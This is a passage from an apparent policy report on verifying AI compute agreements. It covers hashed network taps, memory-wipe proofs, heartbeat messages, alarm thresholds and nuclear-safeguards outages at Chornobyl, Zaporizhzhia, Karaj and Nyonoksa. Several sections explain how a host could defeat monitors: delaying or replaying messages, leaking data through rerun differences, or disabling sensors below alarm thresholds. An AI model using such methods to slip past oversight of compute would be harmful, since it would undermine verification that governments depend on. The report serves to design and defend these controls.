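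The host also keeps the traffic and an index, called a manifest, that lists which hashes belong to which jobs. At any later date the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. In Cankaya's overview, the data goes to an isolated set of computers inside the host's facility, with at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster recomputes the hash, reruns the job to see if it gives the same output, and checks the result against the rules. A short verdict leaves this set of computers only if the clusters agree.

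The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random challenges will hit at least one false record with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, that comes to 96 per cent. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a site with a million chips needs no more challenges than a site with a thousand.

Storage is also affordable. For 100,000 chips answering chatbot users at full speed for a year, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the host would store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. The host's traffic would fill about 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token (a word or part of a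 word) travels in its own packet with its own hash. Hashing packets in groups would greatly shrink the verifier's archive.

The records can miss hidden information even when everything works. Rerunning an AI job does not always give exactly the same output, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a host could hide information in them. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 40 megabits a second could leak this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect better methods for exact reruns to reduce the leak.

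### What the verifier can still challenge

Suppose the taps have run since 1 January and fail on 12 May, while the host's store is undamaged. The verifier can still challenge any of the 132 days up to the failure, because it already holds the hashes and the host cannot alter the data without breaking the match. Only the last group of packets, which the box had not finished hashing, is missing. Cankaya and colleagues treat group size as a trade-off between storage and the work of rerunning jobs. Blackouts are a further reason to keep groups small. With a hash for every hundred packets the loss is trivial, but with one hash a month, a failure on the 30th would leave nearly the whole month without a commitment.

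From 12 May the host may keep recording its own traffic and offer the verifier the recording afterwards. That recording is much weaker evidence because no hash fixed its contents at the time, so the host could have fabricated it just before handing it over. Rerunning the jobs would show that they produce the claimed outputs, but not that the chips did that work in those weeks.

Cutting the line to the verifier does less damage if the taps keep working, because the host still receives its copy of each signed hash and can hand the copies over when the line is restored. The verifier must be able to check that the host has not left any out. Cankaya's overview suggests that the taps could also sign a running summary of all the hashes. If the host dropped one, the rest would not match the next summary.

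The verifier can run new tests on old records as long as both sides keep their halves of the records. After a suspicious blackout, it would probably want to challenge more of the traffic from the preceding weeks than usual, since a host that planned to use the gap may have loaded data or code beforehand. If the host deletes traffic after 30 days, the verifier can only search the last 30 days, so the agreement needs to specify the retention period.

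### If the host loses its store

If the host's store is destroyed, the verifier cannot recover its contents from the archived hashes. Cankaya and colleagues intended this, to protect the host. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up each one the model had produced. The researchers therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or having each hash cover many packets. The surviving hashes would still show when traffic flowed and roughly how much, but not what it contained.

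Under the rule in Cankaya's overview, a host fails a challenge outright if the data is missing or does not match its hash. This is harsher than nuclear practice, where a broken seal is only an anomaly until someone has measured the material. Read literally, the rule means that an honest host whose storage hall burned down would fail every challenge for the period whose data it had lost. The overview says the two sides need an agreed procedure for separating technical errors from malice, but does not specify one.

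There is still a good argument for being strict about missing data. Unlike a nuclear host, an AI host that has lost its data has nothing left for inspectors to measure. If losing data carried no penalty, a host that broke the rules in March could destroy the March records in June for the price of some hard drives. Inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss. A single day is about 0.27 per cent of a year's records, and 3,200 random challenges would have a 99.98 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

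An honest host can protect itself cheaply by keeping a second copy of the records in another building, which would cost roughly another €22.5 million on the pessimistic figures. A cheaper option would be to split each hour's records at random between two buildings, under a rule that both sides fix in advance. One fire would then destroy about half the records of every hour instead of all the records of some months. If a forbidden job had left hundreds of records, some would almost certainly survive.

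The rerunning clusters are less critical. If they burn but the hashes and data survive, the verifier loses only time, because it can make the same challenges once it has new clusters. Putting them in the same building as the host's only store is still a poor choice, since one fire would destroy both the evidence and the means of checking it.

### When layers fail together

Suppose that three monitoring layers each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. Now add a single cause, such as a shared power supply, that has a 2 per cent chance of disabling all three at once:

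0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

The chance of losing everything is now about 2 per cent, roughly 160 times as high as before. Adding a fourth, otherwise independent layer that depends on the same power supply would only lower it from 2.01 to 2.00 per cent. Halving the risk from the shared cause would lower it to about 1 per cent. All these figures are for accidents, not sabotage.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and each does gather its own kind of evidence. But the layers could still fail together, because chips, taps and sensors share a building, and the two layers that use taps and sensors may both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. Anyone designing an agreement would need to look for at least four shared causes of failure.

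Power is the monitors' most obvious weak point. Cankaya's overview lists how to power the taps as an unresolved question. A separate supply for the monitors can fail, or someone can cut it, while the chips keep running. It would be safer to feed the monitors from the same line as the chips and give them backup batteries. A power cut would then stop the computing first, and the monitors would record that it had stopped.

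A passive network tap uses a splitter to copy the light in a fibre, so if the device behind the splitter fails, traffic continues unrecorded. An active tap receives the traffic and sends it on, so if it fails, the connection fails too, unless engineers have built a bypass. Losing the connection is safer for the verifier because the chips lose contact with the outside world as soon as monitoring stops, although they can finish jobs already loaded. The host will want a bypass so that it can keep serving its customers. A bypass that triggers an alarm and works for only a few minutes might satisfy both.

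Layers that share a supplier can also fail together. If one company made every tap, a single flaw could disable them all or let one attacker into all of them. Cankaya's overview recommends building the taps from several minimal devices that come from different supply chains and check each other's hashes. It also favours taps whose logic nobody can reprogram. A bad software update could not disable such taps at every site at once.

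Of the things that several monitoring methods depend on, site access is the one hosts control most directly. Barring inspectors weakens cameras, seals and interviews together, and it reduces confidence in the taps because nobody can check the cables. It has the least effect on the hashes and the log of location checks, which are already outside the host's territory, and on whatever intelligence agencies can collect on their own.

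The verifier may cause a blackout itself. If every site reports to one control room, a fault there would look like a simultaneous failure everywhere, even though no host was at fault. Signed hashes also help in this case, because each host has its own copy and could return the part of the archive that the verifier had lost.

### What engineers have built and tested

Cankaya and colleagues had not built their monitoring box when they published the design in June 2026. They had simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Specialised hardware does this work much faster than a simulation, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Researchers at Rice University have rewritten packet headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second on a programmable switch, and the German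 stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. But those systems serve one trusted owner. Making a tap that two mutually distrustful governments can both trust is new, and specialists still need to try to break it.

The engineering is harder inside the data centre. Amodo Design, a British engineering company, is testing whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest optical links. The results will determine how quickly anyone could deploy inner taps at scale. Short links often use copper cable, which can't be split passively. Tapping those would need the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya, in a study of taps, expects at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The company TamperSec is working on enclosures to protect AI hardware from physical tampering.

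The most concrete measurements are of a method for proving, at the end of a blackout, that a machine's memory has been wiped. The wipe would erase any model trained in secret and still stored in the machines. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes Amodo's test, in which the verifier sends a short random seed and the machine has to fill its memory with numbers calculated from it. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random positions and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is enough time to read a stored number but not to recalculate one, so a machine that answers correctly must have filled its memory with the verifier's numbers.

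The engineers wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate wiping times for one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well would bring the total downtime to about 24 hours, because the test disk averaged only 160 megabytes a second against an advertised 4,000. The engineers may be able to shorten this by writing to several disks at once or wiping them in stages. All the machines that could pass data to each other need wiping at the same time, or a host could move a model from one to the next.

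## Detecting that monitoring has stopped

A verifier has to notice a gap in monitoring before it can ask for a memory wipe or for extra checks on the weeks before the gap. Many alarms signal only when something is wrong, so a broken alarm is as silent as a working one with nothing to detect. If a monitor sent a message only when somebody opened a server cabinet, a saboteur could cut its cable and then open the cabinet without alerting the verifier.

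### Messages on a schedule

Each device should send a message at fixed times, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing message is itself a warning. The IAEA calls the contents of such messages state-of-health data, which cover whether the equipment is working and especially any sign of a fault, reduced capacity or tampering. For a power meter on a rack of AI chips, a message might give the battery charge, the temperature, the free space on the recorder and whether anyone has opened the case. Some of this data can warn of a blackout before it starts. For example, if a recorder has nine days of space left, a technician can deal with it before it fills up.

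The stream of hashes from a network tap could do the same job. The design by Cankaya and colleagues already controls the timing of the hashes that leave the site. If the tap also sent a hash when no traffic had passed, the verifier could tell an idle cluster from a tap that had stopped working. Host and verifier both receive the hashes, so they would see the stream stop at almost the same time. They would then have little to dispute if an agreement attached consequences to the date a blackout began.

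A lost monitoring link can also delay the host's work. Before an operator welds a spent-fuel canister shut, IAEA software checks the records and can notify the operator when welding may go ahead. If the link is down, the operator gets no notice and waits. An AI agreement could likewise require such a notice before a very large training run starts.

If the host can forge scheduled messages, it can hide the fact that monitoring has stopped. Each message therefore needs a sequence number and an authentication code, which the device calculates from the message, the number and a secret key. If message 4,813 arrives straight after 4,811, then 4,812 has been lost, whether by accident or deliberately. If 4,811 arrives twice, somebody has replayed an old message, and if anyone changes a single digit, the code no longer matches. The device has to keep its counter in memory that survives a power cut,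 because otherwise the numbering will start over after every restart and look like a replay.

Sequence numbers and authentication codes do not reveal delay. A host that controls the line could hold every message back for a day, then pass them all on in the right order. The device can timestamp each message, but its clock may drift, or the device may get the time from a network that the host runs.

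The verifier can detect replayed recordings by sending the device an unpredictable number. The device must return a code calculated from that number and its own key within a short deadline, and an earlier recording cannot contain the right code. The host can carry the challenge over its own network because it can neither guess the number nor work out the code. It may prefer this to giving a foreign government a network connection into the building.

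The challenges should come at random moments, because a host that knew the timetable could reconnect a device just for the test. If they come once an hour on average, the probability that a device absent for three hours misses none is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. For six hours, the probability is about 0.25 per cent.

### Devices that still report

A correct answer to a challenge shows that something holding the right key is switched on and connected, but not that the readings are true. Someone may have copied the key to another machine, or altered the device's software while leaving the key intact. Or the device may be working correctly while its surroundings have changed, as when a power meter sits on a cable that no longer feeds all the chips. In each case the verifier would still receive every message on time, but this counts as a blackout under the definition used here because the data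 are no longer trustworthy.

Tamper indication is the main defence against interference with the device itself. The IAEA defines it as physical or electronic evidence of any unauthorised or undeclared attempt to access or alter its equipment, or to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of equipment, containment or data. Under that definition, failed attempts count as tampering, and so does reading out a secret key, even though it changes nothing. A repair that the host has declared and the agency has approved does not count.

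A device could also be compromised before it arrives. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others of ways to check a chip for anything its designers or makers have hidden in it. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon afterwards. The tap design therefore uses no processor that both sides must trust.

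Comparing records from different monitoring layers is the best way to catch a working device that is measuring the wrong thing. If the network taps record an idle hall while the power meter shows it drawing nearly full load, at least one of them is wrong. The opposite mismatch, heavy traffic with little power use, is equally suspicious. Neither mismatch identifies the faulty device, so someone has to inspect the equipment in person. To defeat the comparison, a host would have to falsify both records so that they agreed hour by hour, which is much harder than falsifying one.

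Cameras are useful here because they can watch the other monitors. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, partly to make sure nobody interferes with the rest of the verification equipment. Scher and Thiergart would aim cameras mainly at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them, and would have both sides monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves. They think the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough if the two sides monitored them jointly, and they rate this as feasible within two years. The inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the host's.

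Some problems will still escape every remote check. If somebody moves a camera slightly, it may keep sending authentic pictures of the wrong door, and there may be no other instrument covering the right one. Inspectors therefore have to visit even when every device is reporting normally.

### Detection delay

Detection delay can be as long as the reporting interval plus the time the verifier needs to confirm that monitoring has stopped. If a device fails just after sending a message, the verifier won't notice until the next one is due. It then has to rule out a lost message by asking again, trying another line and calling the host, and it may have to send someone to the site. With one message a day and a day to confirm, the delay is up to two days.

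The IAEA uses "detection time" differently, to mean the time available to detect a step towards a bomb, such as the time between the diversion of material and the end of the process. The delay in detection has to be shorter than the time available, by enough to give governments time to act.

For AI, the available time depends on how much computing is at stake and how many chips can do it. The 10,000-chip site described at the start would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 chips would need about three days, and a million would need about seven hours. A two-day delay would leave plenty of time at the smallest site and use up most of it at the middle one, but at the largest the run would finish before the delay ended. It would therefore make little sense to set the same delay for every site.

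Sensors can report more often without sending much data. If 10,000 sensors each sent 200 bytes every minute, the verifier would receive about 14.4 million messages a day, totaling less than three gigabytes. Nearly all of the delay would then be the time taken to confirm an alarm, which depends on how many other alarms the verifier's staff are dealing with.

Some violations finish too quickly for any schedule of checks to catch. A one-terabyte model would take 80 seconds to leave a data centre over an ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second link. No verifier will confirm an outage in that time, so taps at the outer boundary need to cut the connection when they fail, as an active tap without a bypass does. Detection speed matters more for taps inside the data centre and for power meters, because the forbidden work they are meant to reveal takes hours or weeks.

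### False alarms

If a verifier has 10,000 sensors and each fails once in five years on average, about 5.5 fail every day, or 2,000 a year. That is about two-thirds of the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide in a year, so a verifier that sent a team to investigate every failed sensor would do little else. Most single failures therefore have to go to a repair technician, with a record of the date and what the sensor was monitoring.

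Several failures at once are a better sign of trouble. Suppose 1,000 of the sensors are in one building. The expected number of failures there, λ, is 1,000 divided by the 1,826 days in five years, or about 0.55 a day. If the failures are independent, they follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of five or more in one day is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

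That comes to about 1 in 3,800. With ten such buildings monitored, a threshold of five is a compromise, as the figures for other thresholds show.

| Failures in a day that trigger an alarm | Chance in one building on one day | False alarms across ten buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 55 | One every 5 or 6 days |
| 4 | 1 in 410 | One every 6 weeks |
| 5 | 1 in 3,800 | About one a year |
| 6 | 1 in 43,000 | About one every 12 years |

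The IAEA treats this as a choice between two errors. The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that its statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. The agency sets α before a test and generally keeps it small, for instance 1 per cent, to limit the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate. The non-detection probability is the β in the sampling formula for cans of uranium. The agency commonly sets it at 80, 50 or 10 per cent, for low, medium and high verification respectively. In the storeroom of 100 cans, the low level would mean measuring 5 cans and the high level 37.

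These percentages don't transfer directly to sensors. Nuclear inspectors typically test each area of a plant for missing material about once a year, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable. A verifier that tested ten buildings every day at the same rate would run 3,650 tests a year and raise about 36 false alarms. The parties to an AI agreement would do better to decide how many false alarms a year they can both accept, then set the threshold to match.

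A high threshold also makes small-scale sabotage harder to detect. With a threshold of five, someone who disabled four sensors in one day would have a 58 per cent chance of going undetected, because the total would reach five only if another sensor failed by chance. A second test over a longer period would detect much of this sabotage. The building should normally lose about 16 sensors in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 4. Disabling even one extra sensor a day would raise the total to about 46, far more than chance would produce.

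Counting failed sensors is not enough, because a few sensors matter much more than the rest. A host that wanted to carry chips out of a side door would need to disable only the two sensors watching that door. If the 1,000 sensors are paired, with both sensors in a pair covering the same spot, independent failures should disable both sensors in some pair on the same day only about once in 18 years. The verifier can therefore treat any such double failure as an alarm. This works only if repairs are quick, because if each dead sensor waits a week for a technician, independent failures will leave both sensors in some pair down at once about every 16 months.

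### Why failures cluster

This arithmetic assumes that sensors fail independently. In real buildings, many share a power line, a network switch or a software version, and batteries fitted on the same day tend to run down in the same month. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine appeared to have stopped transmitting because of power losses or damage. Those stations measure radiation for safety and are not safeguards equipment, but they also need electricity and a working communications line. Independent faults would almost never stop so many stations from transmitting at once.

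Clustered failures cause most of the false alarms. If each of the ten buildings loses power or its network twice a year, these outages alone trigger 20 alarms, compared with about one from independent failures at the threshold of five. Raising the threshold does not help, since a network failure silences all 1,000 sensors and would exceed even a threshold of 500.

A verifier can interpret outages better if it maps in advance which sensors share a power feed, switch or software version. If 40 sensors behind one switch stop reporting together, it can count that as one event and ask about the switch first. Five failures on five separate feeds would rank as more serious. The verifier should not dismiss the clustered failures, though, because someone could use a power cut to hide the disabling of a particular camera. Every sensor in the group still has to resume reporting and deliver the data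 it recorded.

The thresholds need updating as well, since failure rates change. Zaporizhzhia lost all its outside power 25 times between the start of the war and mid-August 2026, and Rostampour reports that 13 of those losses came in the last four months of that period. The monthly rate was then about 13 times what it had been over the preceding four years. A threshold based on the long-run average would have produced far too many alarms this summer, and one based on this summer's rate would be far too lax for a quiet year.

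### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine interrupted the IAEA's data several times. Russian troops seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022, and its data stopped reaching Vienna on 27 February, according to an IAEA summary report from that April. The agency announced the loss on 8 March, as The Moscow Times reported in *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022). A day later, the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022) added that data had also stopped coming from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, which Russia controlled by then.

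The agency did not yet know the reason. It knew that the equipment stored data locally, but it was unsure how much space was left and whether the systems were still running. State-of-health data should show both. The IAEA's remote systems send that data along with the pictures, so one broken link can cut off both. With a separate, very low-bandwidth channel for state-of-health messages alone, the agency would have known whether the recorders were still working.

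Zaporizhzhia was sending data again by 11 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 18* (2022), while Chornobyl still sent none and the South Ukraine plant had intermittent transmission problems. Russian forces left Chornobyl on 31 March. Inspectors visited the site on 26 and 27 April, 59 days after the data had stopped, and restored continuity of knowledge by measuring the nuclear material there. Technicians with them upgraded the monitoring systems and set up satellite links. In early May, the IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) reported that the agency had recovered the data from all the unattended systems at the site, and *Update 75* (2022) that transmission was fully working again.

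So the agency had two independent sources of evidence about what had happened at Chornobyl during the gap, the recordings and a new measurement of the material. An AI verifier would have to rely on the recordings alone.

Zaporizhzhia's link failed again on 30 May. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2022) attributed the failure to Russian troop activities, which had interrupted service from Vodafone, the mobile phone company that carried the IAEA's data. The IAEA said the link came back on 12 June. It then began downloading the camera images from the missing days to confirm that it had maintained continuity of knowledge. Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022) reports that Energoatom, the plant's Ukrainian operator, dated the reconnection to 10 June and said its protected servers had kept all the data for the period.

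On 25 June the link went down for a third time. Energoatom, the plant's operator, said in *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022) that the occupiers had cut off every Ukrainian mobile network in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant. When a town's mobile networks go down, every camera and seal that depends on them stops sending data, however many there are. Energoatom restored the connection on 1 July, while the mobile networks were still down, and the IAEA's *Update 85* (2022) gives the same date.

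The pattern of missing data helped IAEA technicians diagnose the outages. When all of Zaporizhzhia stopped sending data at once, they concluded from Vienna that the plant's communication systems had failed. At Chornobyl that same month, only two facilities stopped sending data, and the IAEA's *Update 84* (2022) attributed this to safeguards equipment on the site that technicians would have to repair in person. Working out who caused an outage is harder and requires more evidence than the pattern.

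By September, the IAEA (2022) had told its board that it had recovered all the safeguards data from both sites. That is encouraging, but the Ukrainian staff at both plants wanted the links restored and worked to restore them. We can infer much less from this case about whether inspectors could recover data from a host that wanted it lost.

Recovering the data did not make up for the missed visits. The agency had been able to plan fewer inspections in Ukraine because the remote systems worked so well, and it could not carry out its planned checks at Zaporizhzhia until September. By then, two reactors there that had been refuelled and left open for inspection had passed the usual limit of 12 to 14 months between inventories.

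The 59-day gap at Chornobyl also gives a rough idea of how much storage the recorder in an AI monitor would need. At the pessimistic rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for 100,000 chips, 59 days of hashes would take up about 32 petabytes. If each hash covered a hundred packets, the hashes would fit on about a dozen ordinary hard drives. The drives would need a sealed case and a place in the building that a fire in the server hall is unlikely to reach.

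## Telling sabotage from accident

A surviving recorder may eventually show what happened during a blackout, but the verifier has to decide how to treat the host long before anyone has read it. The equipment may have failed on its own, the host may have disabled it, or a third party may have attacked it. Even people with full access to a site can get this wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic saboteurs (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020). European security researchers eventually found the worm.

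### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Ordinary fault | Deliberate act by the host | Attack by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Any date, more often in storms or during maintenance | Just before a large computing job or a chip delivery | During a conflict, or before talks the attacker wants to wreck |
| Pattern | Everything on one power line or switch | Monitors stop while the chips keep running | Damage to the building and chips as well, unless the attacker wants to frame the host |
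| Repair | Host asks for technicians quickly | Delays, conditions, disputes over access | Host reports the attack but may close the site to investigate |
| Storage media | Usually intact | Missing, blank or late | Damaged, with fragments in the wreckage |
| Conduct elsewhere | Other sites stay open | Other sites may become less open too | Other sites stay open, perhaps with tighter security |

The time of a failure is easy to establish but is weak evidence of sabotage on its own, because some innocent failures will happen just before a chip delivery by chance. Which equipment stopped is stronger evidence. A fault that stops only the monitors lets the host use the chips unobserved, while a power cut that also stops the chips leaves it without the computing it needs to cheat. The electricity supplier's meter can often show which of the two happened, although a host state may control the supplier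 as well.

The best evidence that a failure was accidental is behaviour that would be much riskier for a guilty host, such as letting technicians in the next morning, handing over every storage unit and leaving the wreckage where it fell. Expressions of regret are weaker evidence because any host can offer them.

A host's past conduct is less reliable evidence than it seems, because an attacker can exploit it. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, attackers prefer to imitate whoever is already the most aggressive, or whoever's attacks are easiest to detect and attribute. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Similarly, a rival looking for a host to frame would probably choose one with a history of broken monitors.

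### Karaj, 2021

The workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Four IAEA cameras filmed it so that inspectors could tell whether anyone was diverting parts to a secret plant. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with the world powers. The cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement in which Iran stored the recordings and would hand them over if the parties restored the deal.

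On 23 June, the day before an extension of that arrangement expired, an apparent attack damaged the workshop. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021) reports that Iran first suggested it had foiled a sabotage plot, but satellite images then showed pieces of the roof missing. Iran blamed Israel.

Iran said it had removed all four cameras after the incident. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a report to its board on 7 September, says the agency asked to see the cameras on 9 July, got no reply, and asked again on 12 August. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the attack, at the offices of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran instead of in the workshop. One camera was in pieces, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed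 them without examining them. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains.

The Pioneer reported that Mohammad Eslami, who ran the Iranian organisation, then gave two explanations on the same day. He said the cameras were no longer necessary because the other parties had not kept their side of the nuclear deal, and also that "terrorist operations" had damaged them.

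On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the IAEA's equipment and replace its storage media. It then allowed this work at every necessary location except Karaj, where it turned inspectors away on 26 September. The IAEA reported that day that the refusal was contrary to the agreement. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that the agreement did not cover Karaj because the site was "still under security and judicial investigations", according to EA WorldView (2021).

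Iran refused two more visits in October. Iran then wrote to the agency that it was investigating whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, as Davenport reported in *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, "categorically" rejected this and offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras with agency staff present. The Wall Street Journal reported that the workshop had restarted in August and had made parts for about 170 centrifuges, though it had no evidence that Iran was diverting them.

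Iran and the IAEA settled the access dispute on 15 December, 175 days after the attack, and the IAEA reported the terms to its board the same day. Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse a sample camera in the presence of inspectors, and the agency would reinstall cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Washington had threatened to call a special board meeting if Iran did not agree, according to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022). The agency installed the new cameras on schedule, but their recordings stayed under seal in Iran.

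The agreement did not deal with the missing recording unit. Two days later a reporter asked Grossi whether the footage could simply have vanished, and Business Recorder quotes him as answering, "We have doubts about that". Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that sabotage had destroyed the records, and Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* quotes an Iranian official who blamed the IAEA for not preventing the attack. On 19 January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make the parts in Isfahan instead of Karaj, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA* (2022), so the new cameras at Karaj soon no longer monitored production.

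The attack can explain why one camera was destroyed and another damaged. It cannot explain why two cameras that looked intact stopped recording, because Iran took those down itself. Iran may well have been the victim of sabotage on 23 June and still have been responsible for most of the blackout that followed, which a procedure designed to find a single culprit would have missed.

The missing unit is harder to judge. The explosion may have destroyed it, somebody may have hidden it, or Iranian investigators may have kept it as evidence. An early inspection of the wreckage might have shown which, but Iran had sole control of the wreckage for ten weeks and had moved it. Iran's case for keeping inspectors out was also weak, because a workshop safe enough for production from August was probably safe enough for somebody to fit a camera.

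### The silent Russian stations, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from satellite images and ship-tracking data that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

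The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that looks for signs of nuclear explosions. Seven of its stations that sample the air for radioactive particles were in Russia. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the Defence Ministry ran those stations and had also conducted the missile test. By 13 August only two of the seven were still sending data. Most press reports put the number of silent stations at four, but Webb's figures imply five.

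The CTBTO's head published a computer model of the wind, summarised in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, that shows the cloud reaching Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo in Siberia on 13 August. Meduza reported that Dubna and Kirov were the first stations to stop transmitting, and Webb dates the first outages to two days after the accident, the day the modelled cloud reached Dubna. Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Bilibino in the far north-east stopped the same day, which fits the model less well, because the cloud would have reached it later, if at all. Meduza also reported that the two stations that kept working were off the cloud's path.

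Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, later said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. Outside analysts suspected that Russia wanted to avoid embarrassment at home or to hide the engine's design, which the mix of radioactive particles could reveal. But Russia's weather service soon published a list of particles found near the site, and the list pointed to nuclear fission. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, asked whether that openness meant the stations had gone silent by coincidence after all. He cited a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely.

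By a rough calculation, if each station lost its link once a year on average, at independent times, the chance of at least five of the seven doing so in a given five-day period would be about one in 100 million. But this rules out only independent faults. A network problem, which Russia blamed, could silence several stations at once, and the calculation doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The order of the failures is better evidence. A fault in a shared network would probably have silenced the stations together, or in an order unrelated to the wind. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna quoted in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, thought the pattern could mean somebody had deliberately switched off the stations downwind of the accident.

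Two stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were transmitting again by 20 August and sending their data from the outage. That fits either explanation, because a station would have data to send whether its link had broken or its operator had unplugged the link. Overall, a deliberate switch-off is much more likely, but nobody outside Russia has proved it.

### How far an outage should raise suspicion

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the suspicion a verifier already has with the evidence of an outage:

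P(cheat | outage) = P(outage | cheat) × P(cheat) ÷ [P(outage | cheat) × P(cheat) + P(outage | honest) × P(honest)]

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a host is cheating. In a given year, a cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of causing a serious outage, and an honest host has a 2 per cent chance of suffering one. These figures are invented to show the method. Of 1,000 such hosts, 50 would be cheating, and 25 of those would have an outage. Of the 950 honest hosts, 19 would have one. Cheating hosts would account for 25 of the 44 outages, so a single outage raises the verifier's estimate that a host is cheating from 5 to 57 per cent.

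If better equipment cut accidental outages to 0.2 per cent a year, the 950 honest hosts would have about two outages between them, and the chance that an outage came from a cheat would rise to 93 per cent. An outage would look the same to outside observers as before, and would be stronger evidence of cheating only because accidents had become rarer. Spare batteries and second data links therefore make accusations more accurate, as well as keeping the data flowing.

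More reliable monitoring equipment also brings governments with different suspicions closer together after an outage. For example, an ally of the host might start with a 1 per cent suspicion of the host and a rival with 20 per cent. If honest outages occur at a rate of 2 per cent, an outage would raise the ally's suspicion to 20 per cent and the rival's to 86 per cent, and they would probably disagree about what to do. If the rate is 0.2 per cent, their suspicions would rise to 72 and 98 per cent.

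Instead of causing outages half the time, a cheat could cause them exactly as often as an honest party has them by accident, and the verifier would then learn nothing from an outage. But if the honest rate is 2 per cent a year, the cheat gets only one blackout every 50 years on average, and at 0.2 per cent it gets one every 500. Reliable equipment therefore limits even a cheat that the verifier can never identify.

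Later evidence updates the figure in the same way. If a cheat would fail to produce the recordings in 60 per cent of cases and an honest host in 10 per cent, missing recordings raise the 57 per cent to 89 per cent. If the host instead admits inspectors promptly, which cheats might do 20 per cent of the time and honest hosts 90 per cent, the 57 per cent falls to 23 per cent. These updates assume that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the host is cheating, which is often untrue. For example, a war can both burn the recordings and keep inspectors away, so counting both against the host would overstate the probability that it cheated.

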